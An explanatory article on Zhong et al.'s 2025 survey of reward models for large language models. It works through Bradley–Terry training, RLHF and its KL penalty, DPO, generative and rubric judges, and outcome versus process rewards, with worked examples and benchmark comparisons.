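# Zhong et al.'s 2025 survey of reward models for large language models

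## The survey and the reward models it describes

A reward model is a trained model that scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers use one because a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any new answer, as often as a training run needs.

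Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this idea to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well on the reward model. That step used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, which is the reason for having a reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the language model being trained the policy.

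*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* is a beginner's guide to research on reward models. Jialun Zhong, Wei Shen and eight co-authors at Peking University, Fudan University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Ant Group posted it as a preprint in April 2025. They describe it as the first comprehensive survey devoted to reward models in the era of large language models. They limit it to "parameterized" reward models, whose scores depend on learned weights. This excludes fixed checks, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key, although they return to such rule-based rewards when they discuss future directions and open questions.

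The survey's map follows the life cycle of a reward model, from the data that goes in to the jobs the score does:

- Preference collection, from humans or from other AI models.
- Reward modeling by type: discriminative (a language model with an added output layer that returns numbers), generative (a language model that judges by producing text, or through the probability it gives to a verdict word) and implicit (a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities).
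- Reward modeling by granularity: outcome (one score for a whole answer) and process (a score for each step of the reasoning).
- Usage: data selection, policy training and inference.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Training usually starts from an existing language model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) replaces that model's last layer, which turns its internal state into word probabilities, with a linear layer that outputs a single number. The model processes the prompt and the answer together, and the number at the last token is the score.

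At first that number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the version for language models by writing each strength as the exponential of a score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with scores $r$, this gives

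$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$

Take scores of 2 and 1. The strengths are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73. So the reward model predicts that a judge will prefer the first answer 73 percent of the time. (A beginner who checks this against the survey will get a different number. Its appendix prints the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would give 0.27 and make the better-scored answer the likely loser. The training objective printed just below it is correct.)

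Training then searches for the weights that make the labels in the data as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

averaged over all the pairs. For scores of 2 and 1 the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. A few other cases show how it behaves:

| Score of the preferred answer | Score of the rejected answer | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
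|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores equals one minus the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore change the weights a lot, while those it already orders correctly and confidently barely change them. This makes learning efficient when the labels are right, but it also gives the most influence to labels that annotators chose by mistake.

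Only differences between scores enter the formula. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 102 and 101 are equivalent to 2 and 1. The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the loss, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 2 for some tax advice therefore do not establish that the poem is better.

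The formula also uses only one number per answer. If it predicts that judges will mostly prefer A to B and B to C, it must also predict that they will mostly prefer A to C, but a group's preferences don't always follow this pattern. Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right.

Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so the team kept all pairs from one prompt in a single batch and averaged their losses. Meta's Llama 2 team wanted the loss to reflect how much better the preferred answer was, which plain pairs don't record, so they subtracted a margin from the score difference. For instance, if annotators rated two answers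 5 and 2, the margin could be 3. If the reward model then scored those answers 2 and 1, the loss would be 2.13 instead of 0.31, which pushes the model to spread the scores further apart. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains from it.

### What the score is for

Data selection is the simplest of the survey's three uses. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is a 2023 method that works in a loop:

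1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and the top answer for each prompt survives.
3. The policy trains on the survivors with the ordinary next-token loss, just as if a person had written them.
4. The updated policy writes the next batch.

The rejection-sampling chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same core procedure of generating answers, ranking them, and fine-tuning on the best. In the Manning edition, Lambert calls the technique one of the most widely used and least documented in preference tuning. One undocumented choice is whether to keep the best answer for each prompt or the best answers in the whole batch. The arithmetic above supports the first option, since comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't calibrate scores across different prompts. Both options remove the rejected answers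 from the data, so the policy learns nothing from them about what to avoid.

Policy training does use the bad answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model (whose weights stay fixed) scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights. The algorithm in InstructGPT was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It relies on a second network, the value model, to predict what score to expect; answers that beat the prediction become more probable and answers that fall short become less so. The quantity to maximize is

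$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The fraction measures how much more probable the answer has become since then, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalized. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

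Without the penalty, the policy could drift into text unlike the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* lists preventing this as one of the penalty's two functions. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

The PPO experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) mostly fixed $\beta$ at 0.05. Suppose training has made every token of a 100-token answer 1.2 times as probable as before. The log of the probability ratio for the whole answer is then $100 \times \log 1.2 \approx 18.2$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a penalty of 0.91. An answer that scores 2 therefore has a net reward of 1.09, slightly more than an answer that scores 1 and has not become any more probable. The experiments with larger reward models, of 70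 billion parameters, used a lower $\beta$ of 0.0325, on the grounds that a better reward model is harder to overoptimize. With that value, the penalty in the example falls to 0.59 and the net reward rises to 1.41.

This is a fairly loose constraint. The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\beta$ at 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A policy that reached the optimum would put nearly all its weight on the answer with the highest score, unless the original model had given that answer an extraordinarily low probability. In practice, much of the restraint probably comes from stopping training long before that point.

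The survey's appendix describes the KL term as a constraint on the size of the policy update, which conflates two safeguards. Because the reference model in these experiments never changes, the KL term penalizes the policy's total drift since the start of training. PPO separately limits the size of each update by clipping its objective, as Wu (2025) explains in *Sailing AI by the Stars*, but many small updates can still take the policy far from its starting point.

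The third use is at inference, where the policy's weights stay fixed and the reward model chooses among its outputs. In best-of-N, the policy samples N answers and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose a policy solves a problem one time in ten. Sixteen independent samples contain at least one correct solution with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, about 0.81. A perfect reward model would therefore raise the success rate from 10 to 81 percent, but a real one will sometimes pick a wrong answer that looks good. Sampling sixteen answers also takes sixteen times the compute of generating one, plus the compute for scoring.

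Best-of-N doesn't use a KL penalty, partly because choosing among N samples can make any given answer at most N times as probable as it was. With N = 16, the logarithm in the penalty could not exceed 2.8, compared with 18.2 in the policy-training example. Best-of-N also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas policy training depends on the gaps between them. In principle, this makes policy training sensitive to a reward model's scale, but the PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* were quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges.

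Guided search uses the reward model earlier, during generation. The policy proposes several next steps, the reward model scores each partial solution, and the search extends the promising branches and abandons the others until one reaches an answer. A bad second step then wastes one step of text instead of a whole solution. Because the reward model must be able to score unfinished solutions, this kind of search usually uses process reward models.

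The applications that the survey lists are dialogue, mathematical reasoning, code, retrieval, recommendation, the generation of audio, images and video, robotics and games.

### Its place among other surveys

The survey's claim to be first is narrow and mostly holds. The earlier surveys that Zhong and colleagues cite covered RLHF as a whole, alignment, or human involvement in reinforcement learning generally. Wu's competing preprint soon followed, in May 2025, and Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) also present *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a systematic review that the field lacked.

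Competing surveys divide the field differently. Wu's *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (2025), the published version of the May preprint, organizes methods mainly by the stage at which a reward acts: training, inference, or after inference, when a model revises a finished answer. It treats rule-based rewards like any other rewards. Yu and colleagues cover deep reinforcement learning in general, with language models as one case among many. They classify work by where the reward comes from, what drives the agent to learn, and what kind of feedback the reward model learns from.

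In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025, revised 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues grade eleven earlier surveys, including Zhong et al.'s, on seven topics. Zhong et al. get full marks for their taxonomy and for training and evaluation. They get partial marks for the other five topics: reasoning in language models, guidance at inference, data synthesis, online reinforcement learning and the problems specific to reward models. Wu gets full marks on four topics. Only Liu and Xu's own survey gets full marks on all seven, but the topics follow its table of contents rather closely, which puts surveys organized differently at a disadvantage.

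The low marks for applications have some independent support, and the survey is a better guide to how people build reward models than to what happens when they use them. The companion reading list that Zhong and colleagues keep on GitHub has 63 entries under reward modeling, including 24 on implicit rewards, compared with 22 under all three uses combined.

The list was also out of date. In a copy from 19 December 2025, eight months after the survey appeared, the newest preprints dated from March 2025. "Outcome Reward", one of the two headings for granularity, had only the placeholder "TBD" under it.

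## Collecting preferences and turning them into scores

A reward model learns the preferences in its comparison data, including the mistaken ones. Zhong and colleagues sort this data by whether people or language models made the comparisons.

### Where the labels come from

Research on human labels has two aims, efficiency and quality. The main way to improve efficiency is to choose which pairs to ask about. Suppose the current reward model gives a 98 percent chance that an annotator will prefer the first answer. The annotator's reply then carries 0.14 bits of information on average. For a pair at 50 percent, it carries a full bit, so some methods pick the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict. But a model can also predict 50 percent because people are evenly split, and then it learns almost nothing from another label. Selecting pairs by information gain avoids this problem because it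 counts only how much a reply would reduce uncertainty about the reward. Most of the methods cited here come from robotics and simulated control, where people compare clips of behavior. Zhong and colleagues give no figures for how many labels these methods save with language models.

To improve the quality of preference data, researchers can pick the annotator best suited to each question or replace a general "which is better?" with specific rules. They can also collect new comparisons of answers from the current policy. This keeps the data in line with the policy as it changes, but annotators have to keep supplying labels during training.

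AI labels are attractive partly because they cost less than human labels. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses both. A language model, guided by written principles, labels which of two answers is less harmful, while people label which is more helpful. One reward model then trains on both sets of labels, so its score combines human and AI judgments.

UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, gets all its ratings from a language model. A pool of different language models answers each instruction, so the answers vary in style and quality. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that each answer is rated on a five-point scale for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gets an overall score. Developers usually turn these ratings into preference pairs,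 so a pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

Zhong and colleagues list three problems with preference data. Annotators' preferences may differ from the researchers'. Annotators also differ in expertise, which adds noise when judging an answer takes specialist knowledge. And ratings can conflict with rankings. Someone might give answer A a 4 and answer B a 5 when reading them separately, then prefer A when comparing them side by side. The training label then depends on whether the researchers asked for ratings or rankings.

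The proposed remedies are filtering, data selection and better synthetic data. These suit plain errors better than real disagreement, which a reward model can represent. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a score gap of 0.41 expresses that split, but a filter that keeps only the majority label makes the preference look unanimous. Switching to an AI judge doesn't solve this either, since a single judge's consistency may only hide the disagreement.

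### Discriminative rewards and the mixture-of-experts question

Besides the basic discriminative reward model, with its single score per answer, the survey puts two variants in this class.

The first variant takes two answers at once and returns a preference between them. Such a pairwise model can pick up small differences and represent circular preferences, which single scores cannot. But it is awkward to use at scale. Fully ranking 16 answers takes 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, and the usual reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for each answer. In their survey on reasoning, Liu and colleagues recommend pairwise models mainly for choosing among a few close candidates.

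The second variant returns several scores. The survey's example is ArmoRM, the model that Wang and colleagues built to make rewards easier to interpret. It works in four steps:

1. A linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The layer learns by regression on the original ratings from eight datasets, so the difference between 5–1 and 3–2 survives.
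2. Most of these ratings rise with verbosity. A correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen so that the correlation disappears.
3. A small network called the gating layer reads the prompt, but not the answer, and gives each rating a weight. The weights add up to one.
4. The weighted sum of the ratings is the score.

If answers are rated only on correctness and safety, answer A might get 0.9 and 0.5, and answer B might get 0.6 and 0.9. If a mathematics prompt produces weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.63. If a prompt about dangerous chemicals produces weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.58.

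This design bears on one of the survey's open questions, "Is Mixture-of-Experts better than BT [Bradley–Terry] Model?" Zhong and colleagues lean towards a mixture of experts, citing its flexibility and better generalization. A mixture of experts is an architecture in which a gate decides how much each of several components contributes, while the Bradley–Terry model is a formula that can be applied to scores from any architecture. ArmoRM uses both. To train its gating layer, Wang and colleagues froze everything else and minimized the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs from ten datasets, with one extra learned scaling factor. The frozen underlying model also came from ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

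The question as posed therefore has no answer, but we can ask whether several weighted ratings beat a single output when both are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built on. It gained about 11 points each on reasoning and difficult chat comparisons, and lost 2.5 on easy chat. These results are encouraging, but ArmoRM also had more training data and the verbosity correction, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from that of the gating. ArmoRM also still gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences, whereas a pairwise model, the real alternative to Bradley–Terry, can.

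### Generative rewards

A generative reward model takes a prompt, one or more answers and an instruction to judge them. In the simplest version, it writes a verdict, and a program extracts the winner or the score from the text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the model's probability of "Yes" as the score.

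This change of format alone gave results comparable to a discriminative model's or slightly better. The larger gains came when the model wrote out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 such checks per solution and averaged the probability of "Yes". In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix, plus $10 each, less 20 percent, for two other services. The candidate solution counted $8 for the two services together instead of $16, so it put his savings at $42 instead of $34. The discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative model's check identified the overlooked word "each", and its averaged score was 0.0015.

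Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, generated the checks used for training, with a correct reference solution to compare against. Without a reference, keeping only the checks that reach the right verdict works poorly, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time.

Judging answers to open-ended requests requires deciding what matters, as well as checking for right answers as in mathematics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model, DeepSeek-GRM, to choose its own criteria. It reads the prompt and the answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques each answer and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Its training used reinforcement learning with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 if the answer labeled best got the highest score, and −1 otherwise. For single answers, the score had to match the label. Because each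 run can produce different principles, developers can sample many judgments and add up the scores. An ordinary discriminative reward model can first discard the worse half of the judgments. RM-R1, another 2025 model, similarly writes its own criteria and reasons through them before it judges.

Both projects compared generative and discriminative models built on the same base model. Liu and colleagues read the discriminative results for GSM8K and MATH500, two sets of mathematics problems, off a published graph.

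| Study | Test | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K, best of 16 | about 91 | 93.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MATH500, best of 32 | about 39 | 44.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | College mathematics, best of 32 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Average of four preference tests | 68.6 | 69.9 (72.8 with 32 filtered samples) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Answers with checkable correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 (63.2 with 32 filtered samples) |

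The verifiers in the first three rows were trained only on grade-school problems, so the MATH500 result suggests that written checks generalize better to harder problems. Liu and colleagues cite a second comparison of models built on the same base model, with gains of 3 to 9 points. They conclude that generative models typically perform better in some reasoning settings.

The last row shows the opposite result. DeepSeek-GRM lost to its discriminative counterpart on tasks where answers can be checked for correctness, even with 32 samples. The advantage in mathematics most likely came from training on careful worked checks, which a general-purpose judge doesn't get. The ablations support this explanation. Without its principles, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.5, below the discriminative model. Long reasoning alone wasn't enough either. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, did worse on a 300-item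 sample of RewardBench than a 236-billion-parameter model that had been through only the first, supervised stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training.

Generative judgments are also expensive. Best-of-32 with 32 checks per solution means 1,024 written checks for one problem, whereas a discriminative model needs 32 quick passes and writes nothing. On MATH500 the generative verifier matched the discriminative model's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five. Five solutions still need 160 checks, which could easily cost more than the 27 solutions saved. A fair test would give both methods the same compute and let the discriminative model spend its share on more candidates. The accuracy figures in the table don't make that adjustment, so they favor generative models somewhat. (A single check was already enough to beat the discriminative model on college mathematics, so the full 32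 may often be unnecessary.)

### Implicit rewards

An implicit reward needs no separate reward model. The best-known version comes from direct preference optimization, or DPO, a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective described earlier:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

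Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy to make the preference labels more likely.

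Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both rewards are 0, the predicted preference is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the preferred answer's log probability from −50 to −45 and lowers the rejected answer's from −48 to −53. The rewards become $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$. Their gap of 1 gives a predicted preference of 73 percent and a loss of 0.31, the same as explicit scores of 2 and 1 would.

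The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the preferred answer's log probability fell from −50 to −52 and the rejected one's from −48 to −60, the rewards would be −0.2 and −1.2, and the loss would again be 0.31, even though the policy had become less likely to write the answer people preferred.

Zhong and colleagues judge that implicit methods generally do worse than explicit models at reward modeling itself, citing RewardBench but giving no figures. Zhang and colleagues also found that DPO models were worse at picking correct solutions than their generative verifiers, including the version without written checks. According to work that Liu and colleagues review, implicit rewards generalize worse than explicit ones to answers from a different policy, with accuracy falling by up to 7 percent.

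This concerns how well DPO models judge answers. A policy can write good answers even if its probability ratios rank other models' answers badly. Explicit reward models also remain useful for DPO. Wang and colleagues note that repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers beat a single round on fixed data by large margins, and the new answers need labels, which usually come from an explicit reward model.

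### Rubrics

Since the survey appeared, much of the work on generative judges has turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produced them in bulk by showing a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, then asking for criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules stated in the prompt, and others are general principles such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the pair using the rubric, and the team kept only rubrics that led it to choose the preferred answer. This is a fairly weak filter, because the model knew which answer was preferred when it wrote the rubric and could have simply described that answer.

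Rubric-RM is a pair of models trained on the surviving data. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other reads the rubric and two answers and picks the better one. In one test, the task was to write a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two competing judges chose an answer that exceeded the limit. Rubric-RM listed three hard rules and five principles, found the violation and chose the other answer.

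OpenRubrics reports an 8.4 percent improvement over baselines of similar size, measured in percentage points. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 across the benchmarks, and the best 7-billion-parameter competitor averaged 61.7. That competitor, a version of RM-R1, had a different base model and already writes its own criteria, so the result is better evidence for this way of training on rubrics than for using rubrics at all. Rubric-RM took 131 seconds for 100 samples, compared with 171 to 260 for the RM-R1 versions of similar size and 26 for a simpler judge.

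The comparison with discriminative models used each reward model to choose preference pairs for DPO. On IFEval, a test of following format instructions, the policy trained with Rubric-RM scored 79.5, while those trained with ArmoRM and Skywork, both discriminative models, each scored 76.0. On InfoBench, which has more open-ended instructions, the ArmoRM policy scored slightly higher than the Rubric-RM policy, 83.5 to 83.0. Rubrics seem to help most when a request contains explicit conditions that a judge can check one by one.

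The survey's three types already cover rubric models. Rubric-RM is generative because it produces its verdict as text, and Liu and colleagues also classify such models as generative. But the scheme doesn't separate models by where their criteria come from. In an ordinary reward model, the criteria are implicit in the parameters. People can also write them in advance, or a model can write new ones for each prompt. This distinction doesn't line up with the three types. ArmoRM, for example, is discriminative, yet its 19 ratings work much like a fixed rubric whose weights change with the prompt. Writing the criteria out lets people inspect and correct them, but it also creates a new way to fail, since a judge that follows an incomplete rubric exactly can still reward the wrong answer.

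## Scoring whole answers or single steps

When a problem has a right answer, a reward model can learn from correctness instead of preferences. For such problems, Zhong and colleagues describe an outcome reward model, which predicts the probability that the whole solution is correct, and a process reward model, which makes a prediction for each step.

Both kinds train with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. For a single prediction, the loss is

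$$\ell(\hat{y}, y) = -\hat{y}\log y - (1-\hat{y})\log(1-y).$$

An outcome model makes one prediction for the whole solution $s$. A process model makes one for each of the $N$ steps, and its losses add up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORM}} = \ell(\hat{y}_s, y_s), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i).$$

The hat marks the label, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the plain $y$ is the model's prediction. Many textbooks use the hat the other way round. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these predictions are meant to be comparable across problems, because each estimates a probability of being correct.

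Suppose the task is to find 16/64 of 20, and a policy writes:

1. Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.
2. A quarter of 20 is 5.

The answer is right, but step 1 is invalid, since the same trick would wrongly turn 26/64 into 2/4. The outcome label is 1, so an outcome model that predicts 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11. The process label for step 1 is 0, so a process model that gives this step 0.9 has a loss of 2.30. Training therefore pushes the outcome model to score the solution high and the process model to score its first step low.

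Ranking whole solutions with a process model requires combining its step scores into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the scores to get the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so this method somewhat favors short solutions.

### Where step labels come from

Uesato and colleagues introduced process reward models in 2022, using step labels from human annotators. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then built a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. The team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score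 from its current process model, since obvious mistakes would have done little to improve that model. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, replaces the annotators with Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by random sampling. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual ways to turn the count into a label. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

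If 6 of 8 continuations from one step reach the right answer, but only 1 of 8 from the next step does, the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.125. The drop suggests that the later step contains a mistake, which one continuation happened to correct. The hard rule labels both steps as good, so the process model is trained to score the mistaken step as good.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much Monte Carlo labels weaken error detection. They trained 7-billion-parameter process models on labels from eight continuations per step and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or accept the solution. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.2, while a model trained on the much smaller PRM800K dataset scored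 56.5.

The any-success rule can explain at most part of the problem. Soft labels preserve the drop from 0.75 to 0.125, yet they also scored 40.2, and requiring more successes before calling a step correct made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues instead blame the practice of judging a step by what comes after it. The success rate depends on which model continues from the step, even though the step's correctness doesn't.

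The hard rule can reject correct steps and accept wrong ones. Suppose a correct step on a hard problem leads to the answer one time in eight. All eight continuations then fail 34 percent of the time, and the rule marks the step as wrong. If the model instead recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the rule accepts that step 57 percent of the time. The results fit this pattern. Hard Monte Carlo labels scored higher than human labels on grade-school problems, 77.0 to 68.2, but lower on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, 20.2 to 44.3.

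To remedy this, the team had a large language model check the same steps, and kept only the solutions where it agreed with the Monte Carlo labels on where the error was. This left about 40 percent of the data. A model trained on that data did about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on filtered data, scored 73.5.

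### Progress and implicit process rewards

Monte Carlo estimates make more sense when the aim is to measure progress. Several methods in Zhong et al.'s survey reward a step by how much it changes the chance of success, a quantity related to the advantage in reinforcement learning. In the example above, the later step would get 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625. A step that only restates the problem would get about 0, even though it is correct. The rewards for all the steps add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one, so adding correct steps that make no progress doesn't raise the total, provided the estimates are accurate. Estimates from eight continuations are fairly rough. The standard error of the difference between two of them can reach 0.25, which is larger than the effect of many useful steps.

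Implicit process rewards need no step labels at all. They use the same log ratio as DPO, but training fits it to labels that say whether whole solutions are correct. The log probability of a solution is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the reward splits up as well:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the reward model being trained, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. A step's reward is the sum of the terms within it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, three steps with log ratios of 4, 3 and −12 get rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and −1.2. The total is −0.5, which corresponds to a 38 percent chance that the solution is correct.

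PRIME, a 2025 method, uses these token rewards in reinforcement learning to supplement the outcome reward. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PRIME keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new solutions, which removes the separate labeling stage.

The weakness is that the label constrains only the total. If the solution above is wrong, training lowers the total without identifying which step was wrong. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained an implicit process model on 197,000 labeled solutions. It scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.7 for a recent Monte Carlo method on the same base model. Implicit rewards might still help a policy learn, but they are poor at locating errors.

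### Choosing among finished solutions

Most direct comparisons of outcome and process models use best-of-N. Liu and colleagues collect the first four results below in their survey on reasoning, and the last comes from Zhang and colleagues. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Study | Test | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K, best of 96 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
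| Lightman and colleagues | MATH, best of 1,860 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, with Llama2-70B as policy | MATH500, best of 256 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, with DeepSeek-67B as policy | MATH500, best of 256 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average of seven tests, best of 8 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final answers on grade-school problems, but the process model reduced errors in the intermediate steps from 4.4 to 3.5 percent.

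Process models became popular because of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where one beat an outcome model by 5.8 points. Both reward models started from GPT-4 and chose among solutions to 500 held-out problems, but neither was used to train a policy. The outcome model learned from 100 ordinary samples per problem, about ten times as much data as the process model, whose data consisted largely of convincing wrong solutions.

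Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with smaller models. Their large process model labeled the same solutions in different ways, so only the form of supervision varied. Models trained on step labels performed best at every data size. Among the outcome models, those trained on the large model's judgments beat those trained on a check of the final answer, probably because solutions like the 16/64 one pass that check. Some of the process model's advantage over ordinary outcome training thus comes from more accurate labels rather than from labeling each step.

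The two reward models in the last row of the table each have 72 billion parameters and are nearly tied. On ProcessBench, however, the process model scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. Their training data differed, so granularity may not explain the whole gap. Finding errors and choosing answers are evidently different skills. Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so a process model gets no credit for rejecting a right answer with bad reasoning, and loses a point if it picks a wrong answer instead. Zhang and colleagues inspected solutions with correct answers by hand and found flawed steps in many of them, especially on hard problems.

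The case for process models is modest for a user who only needs the answer, but much stronger for one who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound.

### The verdict on reinforcement learning

Zhong and colleagues sum up the choice in a table, which reads roughly as follows:

| Reward | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Suits flexible tasks; easy to implement | Accepts right answers with wrong reasoning; sparse |
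| Process | Suits reasoning; dense; controllable | Costly data; weak results from value estimation; hard to define; problems with scaling and generalization |

Sparse rewards come only at the end of an answer, while dense rewards come along the way. The survey reports that process models do well at reranking answers and guiding search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits don't justify the extra computation.

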